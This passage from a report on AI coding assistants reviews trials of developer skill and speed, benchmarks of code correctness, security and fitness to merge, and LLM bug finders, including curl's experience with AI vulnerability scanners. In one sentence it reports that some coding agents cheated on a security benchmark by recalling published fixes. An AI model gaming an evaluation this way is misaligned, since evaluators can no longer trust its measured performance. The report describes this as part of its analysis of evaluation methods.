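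The comparison also left out the worst code, because a first-phase solution had to pass the acceptance tests before anyone else received it. Maintainers' complaints about raw model output are often about code that would have failed those tests. The trial covered only one handover, a few hours' work on a small program, but a poor design may take years to cause serious problems, by which time much of the project depends on it.

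### Whether people understand what the model wrote

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None of them had used it before. Each completed two short exercises, and half could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterward everyone took a quiz without AI.

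The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

In the main trial, people with the assistant weren't significantly faster either, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for those without it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been clearly faster, mostly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for everyone before the main trial. How much time a model saves may therefore depend on how much the person already knows.

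From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
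| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants in the first and last rows all let the model write the code. Those in the last row then asked about it, which took four or five more minutes, and scored more than twice as high. Advising contributors to ask about the code afterward would be useful if the result held up, but the last row contains only two people, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked more questions may already have been keener to learn.

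*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of understanding with a coding agent. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. They were randomly assigned either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students with the agent built better pages in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code.

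Students using the agent could accept its edits automatically without seeing them, all at once, or file by file. Those who accepted edits file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, but they still scored below the average for students who wrote the code themselves.

Both experiments support maintainers who want contributors to do more than glance at a patch. But they tested learners on exercises that somebody else had designed. Matteo Collina planned the Node.js file system himself and knew the surrounding code, so his position was very different from that of a student accepting edits to a game.

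### An early experiment on security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. They randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model that predates ChatGPT. People with the assistant were less likely to write secure code than those without it on four of the five tasks.

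One task was to open a file only if it was inside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant often suggested checking that the file's path began with that name. But "/safedir/../secrets" also begins with it, and leads outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one level". Only 12% of people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it. A test that opens an ordinary file in the folder would pass whether or not the solution was secure.

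On every task, people with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who had written insecure code trusted it more than people who had written secure code did.

The control group had only 14 people, so each person counted for about 7 percentage points. When the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The results on the task in the language C were mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment on C by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs.

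Codex was so much weaker than current models that Perry and colleagues' percentages are now of historical interest. Tests of newer models are a better guide to how often models now write unsafe code. Developers using newer models could still be overconfident about their code's security, since an insecure program usually looks and runs like a secure one, but only a new trial with people could show whether they are.

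### From one developer to a whole company

All but one of these trials followed individuals for a few hours or tasks at a time. In a company, someone else has to review the extra code that developers produce with a model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it includes the extra review work that a trial of single developers can miss.

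The results can also be out of date by the time they appear, because it takes months to recruit people, run a trial and publish it, and a new model may arrive in the meantime. A trial long enough to measure years of code maintenance would produce results about tools that hardly anyone still used.

### New code and mature code

If models help more with new programs than with old ones, that would favor using them for prototypes. The speed results seem at first to fit:

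| Trial | Work | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | A small new web server | 55.8% less |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | A feature in a small, unfamiliar application | 30.7% less (median; not randomized) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Short exercises with an unfamiliar library | No significant difference |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Large projects the developers knew well | 19% more |
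| Becker and colleagues, 2026, returning developers | Their own open-source projects | 18% less (uncertain) |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026, new recruits | A wider mix, including newer and smaller projects | 4% less (uncertain) |

But the trials also differed in their tools, measures and participants, who included freelancers writing a web server from scratch and maintainers with 1,500 commits to a project. Within METR's follow-up, where the tools and rules were the same, the new recruits included people from younger and smaller projects, yet their estimated gain was smaller. The difference may be chance, because the intervals overlap heavily, and developers who held tasks back could have distorted either estimate. Settling the question would require randomly assigning the same people to new and mature code, which none of these trials did.

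There is still good reason to expect larger gains on prototypes. A new program has few unwritten rules for a model to break, and its author doesn't have the years of familiarity with the code that make working by hand fast. Understanding the code poorly also does less harm if it will soon be deleted.

Whether developers learn how to build a prototype themselves matters more if it becomes the product. Balepur and colleagues had students add features to their games without the agent. Students who had previously used the agent did only slightly better than the rest, although they started from better code, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. Similarly, a volunteer who has an agent build a parish-register reader may learn within a morning that the idea works but still not know how to build it.

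## Tests of generated code: correctness, security and fitness to merge

Benchmarks test the code a model writes without a person's help, unlike trials with developers, which measure a person and a model working together. A benchmark gives many models the same programming tasks and grades the results automatically, so researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. Many of the percentages people quote about the quality of generated code come from benchmarks.

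### How a coding benchmark works

The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from popular open-source Python projects. Each task is a problem that somebody reported on GitHub and a developer later fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen on the patched code. One set fails on the old code and passes with the real fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passes on the old code too, and is meant to catch patches that break something else. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model's patch passes both sets.

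Tests that a developer wrote for one fix can give the wrong result for a different fix, so a pass rate can be too low or too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI considered about 30% of these tasks broken. Some tests required details that were not in the task description, so correct patches failed. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete patches passed.

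### A patch that passes every test

Even with sound tests, passing them isn't enough. Suppose the family-tree program gets some people's age at death wrong. Someone born on 10 December 1850 who died on 1 June 1920 was 69, but the program just subtracts the years and shows 70. A model adds these lines to the code that draws a person's page:

```python
age = died.year - born.year
if (died.month, died.day) < (born.month, born.day):
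    age -= 1
```

The arithmetic is right. The hidden tests open three people's pages, find the correct ages and pass. A maintainer would still send the patch back:

- The project already has a function that counts the full years between two dates. Now it has two pieces of code for the same job, and whoever corrects one may forget the other.
- The printed family chart works out ages in another part of the program, so it still shows 70. The fix belongs in code that the page and the chart share.
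- Old parish registers often give only a year. With no month to compare, the program crashes when somebody opens that person's page.

More tests would have caught the crash and the wrong chart, but not the duplicated code, which works today. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a problem. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will end up there.

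### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would reject generated patches that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 generated patches as they would any pull request. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Most had passed the benchmark's tests, and the main analysis used only those.

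METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, but the maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since generated code has recognizable patterns. They also reviewed 47 patches written by people. Their projects had merged all of these years before, so the maintainers might have remembered some.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so a refusal is weak evidence that a patch is bad. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the generated patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' corrected merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rates.

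The maintainers chose a main reason for each refusal. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests for the reported problem without properly solving it. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers refused many of the extra passing patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

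The comparison with people is uneven because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes such as the Node.js file system.

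For newer models, the closest substitute is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers spend over 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards for accepting a change into grading criteria. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The other criteria raise or lower the score of a patch that passes all the blocking ones. A patch can fail if it fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug in neighboring code, even if the request mentioned only the first place.

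| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

These scores understate how many patches were good enough to merge, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. Cognition also deliberately made the tasks difficult. The scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how many of a model's pull requests an ordinary project would accept.

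### How researchers test for security

The most direct way to test a program's security is to attack it. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the server side of a web application, in 392 combinations of task and programming framework. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), BaxBench first runs functional tests to check that the application does what its users want, then attacks it. A solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes the tests and every attack fails.

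Generated code must be tested for both correctness and security, because a program that does nothing can pass a security test. Trying to make code safer can also break it. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, reports that the prompting method with the best security results often broke code that had previously worked.

The original BaxBench team found in early 2025 that even leading models rarely produced applications that were both correct and secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the best closed models did so on 56% to 59% of tasks, and the best open-weight models on 40% to 52%.

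BaxBench applications are written from scratch, but most contributors change an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents SusVibes, a set of 186 realistic feature requests for existing code in which a vulnerability is easy to introduce. Endor Labs, a security company, runs an extended version with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The company tells the agents to follow good security practice, but not which security problems could arise.

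*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages, into three tasks for an agent: filling in a missing function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The agent's instructions don't mention security. The table combines these results with Endor Labs' figures from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

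| Test | Model | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |
| | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
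| | Kimi K3 | about 90% | 16.4% |

In both tests, most of the working code was vulnerable. Even Fable 5.1 left the flaw open in 57% of its working patches.

One of Kimi K3's failures shows that careful work can still produce insecure code. The agent had to rewrite a Java service that imports data from an uploaded archive. It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault with damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had read the uploaded data with a library's default settings, which let a file determine what kinds of objects the program creates, and an attacker can use that to take control of a server. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe setting instead.

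The agents did best on memory safety, such as checking that a long surname fits in the space set aside for it. Pooled across the six models, 34.3% of attempts on those tasks were both working and secure, compared with 0.7% on tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that good programmers write length checks out of habit, while keeping information private depends on a policy that the request never states. For example, an agent asked to add a public page listing everyone in the family tree may well publish the birth dates of living relatives if the request doesn't rule it out.

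Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the others gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Such a sentence is clearly worth adding, but most solutions still failed to be both working and secure, and results barely improved on the tasks about private information.

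These results don't show that models write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues took every task from code in which somebody had left a vulnerability, and they confirmed that the original code fails the security tests, so it would score zero on this benchmark.

### Veracode's 45%

The most widely quoted figure, that 45% of AI-generated code has security flaws, comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 selected tasks that could each be done securely or insecurely. The models wrote insecure code 45% of the time.

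The figure is therefore an average over strong and weak models, on tasks that Veracode chose because they could be coded insecurely. Most code in most programs doesn't carry that risk, so the result doesn't mean that 45% of all generated code is vulnerable. The tasks also cover only four kinds of vulnerability, and one of them accounts for many of the failures. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. If the four kinds counted equally, the other three would have an average pass rate of about 70%.

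Veracode tested 11 newer models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 68%, while six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested, including older ones, the average was 56%, barely changed from an earlier 55%, and Veracode concluded that security had stalled. However, the overall average can stay flat while the best models improve, and Endor Labs' results suggest that they have improved a lot.

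### What has improved since 2025

Language models have improved most clearly at writing code that works. METR puts the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Verified at 40% to 52% in early 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, so the benchmark can measure little further progress. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

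Security has improved too, but from a much lower starting point. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* includes Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, running in the same agent software, Claude Code, that Endor Labs later used for Fable 5.1:

| Outcome, per 100 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 6.1 | 37.4 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 39.2 | 49.8 |
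| Doesn't work | 54.7 | 12.8 |

The secure share of working patches rose from 13% to 43%. But the newer model also produced more patches that work and are vulnerable, because more of its patches work. This is a problem for maintainers because their automatic tests stop many broken patches but let these through. Haynes points out that nobody can tell which 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches are secure without checking all 156. Assuming each check takes half an hour at $100 an hour, checking them all would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run the model. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from this argument, but the arithmetic holds under these assumptions.

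The comparison between the two models isn't exact. In June, Compagna (2026), also of Endor Labs, found that some agents had been cheating, for example by recalling a project's published fix. The company then changed how it evaluated results.

Fitness to merge is harder to compare over time because METR's study and FrontierCode used different tasks and grading methods. *Beyond Passing Tests* suggests that poor quality is now a smaller problem than poor security. On FrontierCode, current models lost 1.25 to 7.59 points to a quality penalty. Their pass rates on SusVibes were 38 to 44 percentage points lower for security tests than for functional tests.

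Many of the remaining problems come from unwritten requirements. Agents in FrontierCode miss the second copy of a bug, and agents in Wu and colleagues' study reveal data that the request didn't tell them to protect.

### Why these aren't the defect rates of merged code

Benchmarks test unreviewed first attempts at selected tasks, so a benchmark result of 60% vulnerable code could be compatible with a much lower rate in merged code. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project receives 1,000 working generated patches, of which 50 touch code where a security mistake is easy to make. If 60% of those 50 are vulnerable and the other 950 patches are not, 30 have a vulnerability. If reviewers catch half of those 30 and merge everything else, 15 of the 985 merged patches, or 1.5%, are vulnerable. Those 15 could still do serious harm.

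Other features of benchmarks make models look better than they would in ordinary use. A model may have seen the answer during training, because both the bug and its fix are public. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified and stopped recommending the benchmark. A model can't remember the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Memorization can also lower a model's score. Wu and colleagues saw Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol reproduce a project's original code, including the vulnerability. Security tests look for particular known flaws, so a patch that passes them may still have a different flaw.

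The result also depends on the software used with the model. Fable 5 produced working and secure patches on 19.6% of Endor Labs' tasks in Claude Code. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% with Cursor. A contributor who uses different software or gives the agent better instructions may get different results.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. For 28 of the fixes, the tests could be checked against the old code. In 17 of those cases the tests passed there too, so they couldn't show that the fix had done anything.

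## Language models as bug finders: methods and measured accuracy

A single input that makes a program fail is enough to show that the program is wrong, whereas a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. When a language model reports a bug with such an input, called a reproducer, maintainers can run it before they spend time on the explanation. A wrong report of this kind should therefore generally burden a project less than a wrong patch. If the program does fail, the maintainer still has a lot to decide.

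### Static analysis without a model

Projects had tools that searched code for faults long before language models. Suppose the family-tree program has a web page that shows scanned photographs:

```python
name = request.args["photo"]
path = "photos/" + name
return open(path).read()
```

The first line takes a file name from the visitor's request, and the last line opens the file. Nothing checks that the file is one of the photographs, so a visitor might be able to read files that should stay private.

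A static analysis tool can find this flaw if it has the right rules. One rule lists the request as a source, a place where untrusted data enters. Another lists `open` as a sink, an operation that is risky with untrusted data. The tool follows the file name through the code and warns if the name reaches the sink without passing through a check that the tool recognizes. Programmers call this taint analysis because untrusted data taints every value built from it.

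Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) note in *IRIS* that CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, has handwritten rules for more than 360 popular Java library modules. It can miss flaws that involve libraries without rules, and somebody has to update the rules whenever a library changes.

The tool produces many false positives because it treats every path it can trace as possible, including paths that the program never takes. Suppose the volunteers add a function that accepts only names from their list of photographs. Unless a rule marks this function as making a name safe, the warning stays. If 40 pages use the function, the tool gives 40 false warnings about the same sound code. Some rules also rely on guesswork. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes a CodeQL rule that looks for sensitive data in log files by checking variable names. A rule like that could wrongly flag a variable that only records whether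 a password is required.

Researchers describe a tool's accuracy with two measures:

precision = real faults reported ÷ all faults reported

recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults in the code

Recall and precision must be considered together to judge whether a bug finder is useful. A tool can reach 100% recall by flagging every line, or 100% precision by reporting only one obvious bug in a large program.

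### Adding a model to the analyzer

Li and colleagues' system, IRIS, uses a language model to supply the missing rules. It looks for one type of vulnerability at a time:

1. CodeQL lists the library functions that the project calls, along with the project's own public functions.
2. The model labels the ones that are sources or sinks for this type of vulnerability.
3. CodeQL uses those labels to trace paths from sources to sinks.
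4. The model reads the code around each path and discards the warnings it judges to be false.

In one Java library, CodeQL alone missed a known flaw because it had no rules for the functions involved. With the model's labels, CodeQL reported eight paths. The model discarded five, and the known flaw was among the remaining three.

Li and colleagues tested IRIS on 120 known vulnerabilities, each in a different Java project. CodeQL found 27 of them (22.5% recall), and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 (45.8%). IRIS needed both GPT-4's sources and its sinks to reach 55. It found 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks.

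Both tools had poor precision. In an average project, about 90% of CodeQL's warnings and 85% of IRIS's were false. These figures overstate the problem because a warning counted as false unless it led to the one flaw that was already known. Li and colleagues also checked 50 of IRIS's warnings by hand and found that 27 pointed to a potential weakness, so 46% of that sample was false. They used a GPT-4 version from January 2024, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

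The last step, sorting the warnings, depends heavily on the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, sorting with GPT-4 improved the results, but small models made them worse because they tended to call everything vulnerable. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) tested how well models sort warnings from Semgrep, another analysis tool. Some models made the results less accurate than Semgrep's own, but each new model did better.

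A model can also write an entire search rule. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QLCoder*, gave an agent the public description of a known vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. The agent wrote a CodeQL rule, and the system ran it on the code from before and after the fix. A rule succeeded if it flagged the old code and did not flag the patched part of the new code. If the rule failed, the agent was given details of the failure and tried again, up to ten times. The agent produced a successful rule for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities, or 53%. A rule took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

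On the 130 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues could use to compare all three systems, the results were:

| System | Known vulnerabilities found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's own rules | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| IRIS | 35.4% | 3.1% |
| QLCoder | 80.0% | 67.2% |

QLCoder's agent was given the known bug, while the other two systems had to search for it, so QLCoder's lead is less impressive than it looks. The table is better evidence about IRIS, whose precision was lower than CodeQL's here, the reverse of the earlier result. QLCoder is useful for finding other copies of a known mistake, and one of its rules led the researchers to two previously unknown bugs in two other projects.

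Researchers disagree about how much of the work to give the model. Wang and colleagues found that their agent did worse when it could run CodeQL freely, because it overused a resource-intensive step. *Less Is More* (2026) points out that work on earlier systems had not compared different degrees of model involvement under controlled conditions. *vEcho* (2026) argues for giving the model more to do. It criticizes IRIS because the model sees only the paths CodeQL reports and keeps no memory of what it has learned. In vEcho, an agent directs the search and uses the analyzer only for leads.

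### Agents that test their own suspicions

An agent can also look for bugs without an analyzer. If it suspects that the family-tree program never checks the length of a surname, it can write a file with a very long surname and run the program on it. If the program crashes, the agent has a reproducer. If it doesn't, the agent can go back to the code, find the length check it overlooked and avoid sending a maintainer a false report.

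Similar checks can improve the rules of a conventional tool. *ARQ* (2026) describes a system that writes small C and C++ programs, runs them to confirm how they behave, and uses them to refine an existing CodeQL rule. The system therefore relies more on how the code behaved than on the model's judgment of it.

The formula for review time per merged change, *t*/*p*, also applies to bug reports, where *t* is the time to check a report and *p* is the share of reports that are right. Suppose one report in nine is right. If checking each report means running a reproducer for five minutes, the maintainers spend 45 minutes per real bug. If it means reading code for an hour, they spend nine hours. A project can tolerate many wrong reports if it can dismiss each one quickly.

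A maintainer also does less harm by wrongly dismissing a bug report, which leaves the code as it was, than by wrongly merging a patch, which adds a fault that may stay there for years.

### Forty-five reports to curl

In October 2026, Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). It uses Mythos, Anthropic's model for security work, along with other Claude models, and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

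One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in late October. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what followed. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, with a reproducer for each and in many cases a suggested patch. The scanner had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg posted the reports publicly over several days to spare his team, and by 18 November they had reached a first verdict on all of them:

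| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scan's precision depends on what counts as a correct report:

precision for vulnerabilities = 5 ÷ 45 = 11%

precision for real faults = (5 + 36) ÷ 45 = 91%

The 91% figure is the better guide to whether the scanner can find bugs in curl, and it is very good. The 11% figure is a better guide to whether its security warnings deserve urgent attention. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but used the label "vulnerability" far too often. That label creates work because the team also writes an advisory for each confirmed vulnerability and works out when the flaw entered the code.

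The figure is low partly because curl had been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it now treats some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs when it might once have accepted them as vulnerabilities. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because earlier in 2026 about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, roughly half the scanner's rate.

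The email also listed 23 problems that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs and the team hadn't yet assessed. Precision for real faults across all 68 reports would fall to 60% if none of these problems is real and rise to 94% if all of them are.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic claimed a true-positive rate of 94.2% for its security findings across all projects. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, thinks curl's verdicts put that rate in doubt. They do if "true positive" means a vulnerability that maintainers accept, but if it means a real fault of any kind, 94.2% is close to 91%, the higher of curl's two results.

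### What a reproducer can't settle

Maintainers may have to decide whether reported behavior is a fault. In May 2026, Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that the curl team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the behavior. The team spent several hours on the five reports. A program can demonstrate such behavior, but only someone who knows what the curl team has promised users can judge whether it is wrong.

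A reproducer also doesn't show how much a fault matters, which might occur only with a combination of settings that nobody uses. Stenberg finds that people usually report something that went wrong for them, while models tend to find problems that no user has run into. Such bugs are often less important, and fixing them takes time from other work. He wrote that if the scanner's findings stayed this trivial, the project might reconsider taking part.

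Stenberg complains that generated reports are always too long, even for simple problems, and that people still write much better ones. A reproducer lets the maintainer check whether the bug occurs without reading the whole report, but whoever fixes it still has to find the cause, which may be explained many paragraphs in.

Some faults are difficult to reproduce. A timing fault might appear once in 10,000 runs, and a fault in a driver might need a device that neither the agent nor the maintainer has. A taint-analysis warning shows a suspicious path through the code, but someone still has to work out whether the program can follow that path.

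The one completely wrong report to curl had the issue backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The curl team rejected it, which took some time, but a report like this can be as dangerous as a bad patch if maintainers apply the suggested change without understanding it. Some of the scanner's other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a maintainer had to analyze the report and write the fix.

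Fixing bugs takes much longer than finding them. On 18 November, 11 of the 41 real faults were still open. Across all projects, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. The ledger probably misses many fixes, since VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But in two months the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. It also listed more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. While a finding waits in a queue, somebody else can report the same bug, and maintainers may then have to read both reports.

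### Why recall stays unknown

The curl team could calculate precision because it had all 45 reports. Recall also requires the number of vulnerabilities the scanner missed, which nobody knows. The scanner found five, which would be half of the total if it missed five others and a tenth if it missed 45.

In August 2026, two AI scanners missed flaws in curl that a third then found. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and sent curl 29 reports within days. The maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The first two scanners therefore had zero recall on the flaws that remained, although they may have found many others earlier.

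Fort works for AISLE, which sells such scans, and the article's title presents the result in the most favorable light. However, curl's maintainers decided which reports were correct, and Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE reported anything. AISLE's system also missed five vulnerabilities that the OSS Scanner found in November, unless the project introduced them after AISLE's scan. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026, from all sources.

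Researchers get around the problem by testing tools on flaws that people have already found, as Li and colleagues did. This gives the exact percentage of known flaws that a tool finds, but those may be easier to find than the ones still hidden, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. QLCoder's success rate was 58% on vulnerabilities from before 2025 and 46% on those from 2025. Wang and colleagues considered its performance consistent, but some of the difference could be due to older vulnerabilities appearing in the training data.

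For the same reason, a count of bugs is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. Mythos found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, compared with one in curl's May scan. Paganini reports that the number impressed Mozilla's security team, though Mozilla also said that elite human researchers could have found all of them. The model's advantage was speed, which is a substantial benefit because it gives attackers less time to find a flaw before Mozilla fixes it. But calculating the model's precision would also require the number of wrong reports, and calculating its recall would require the number of flaws it missed.

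The contrast between 270 and one also reflects how many bugs were left to find. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg saw no evidence in the May scan that Mythos was better than those earlier tools. He was still firm that AI tools find flaws much better than traditional analyzers do, and that a project using an AI tool for the first time will probably find a huge number of flaws.

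### Reviewing patches as they arrive

A model can also look for bugs in a patch before a project merges it, while the person who sent it is still available to answer questions. curl uses GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code to check pull requests this way. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes a system that Google engineers built to review Linux kernel patches. According to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026), Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list, and Google pays for the service.

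Sashiko works through eleven stages, most of which approach the patch as a different specialist might:

| Stages | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Judges the aim of the patch, and whether the code does what its description claims |
| 3–7 | Looks in turn for errors in logic, use of memory and other resources, coordination between parallel tasks, security, and control of hardware |
| 8–9 | Merges duplicate concerns and drops those that conflict with what it has already ruled out |
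| 10 | Checks the remaining concerns, filters out false positives and estimates severity |
| 11 | Writes an email with comments next to the relevant lines |

An earlier version of Sashiko had nine stages and did all the merging and checking in one of them. The extra stages give the system more chances to discard a false concern. None of the current eleven stages runs the patched kernel, so developers have to judge each comment by its argument.

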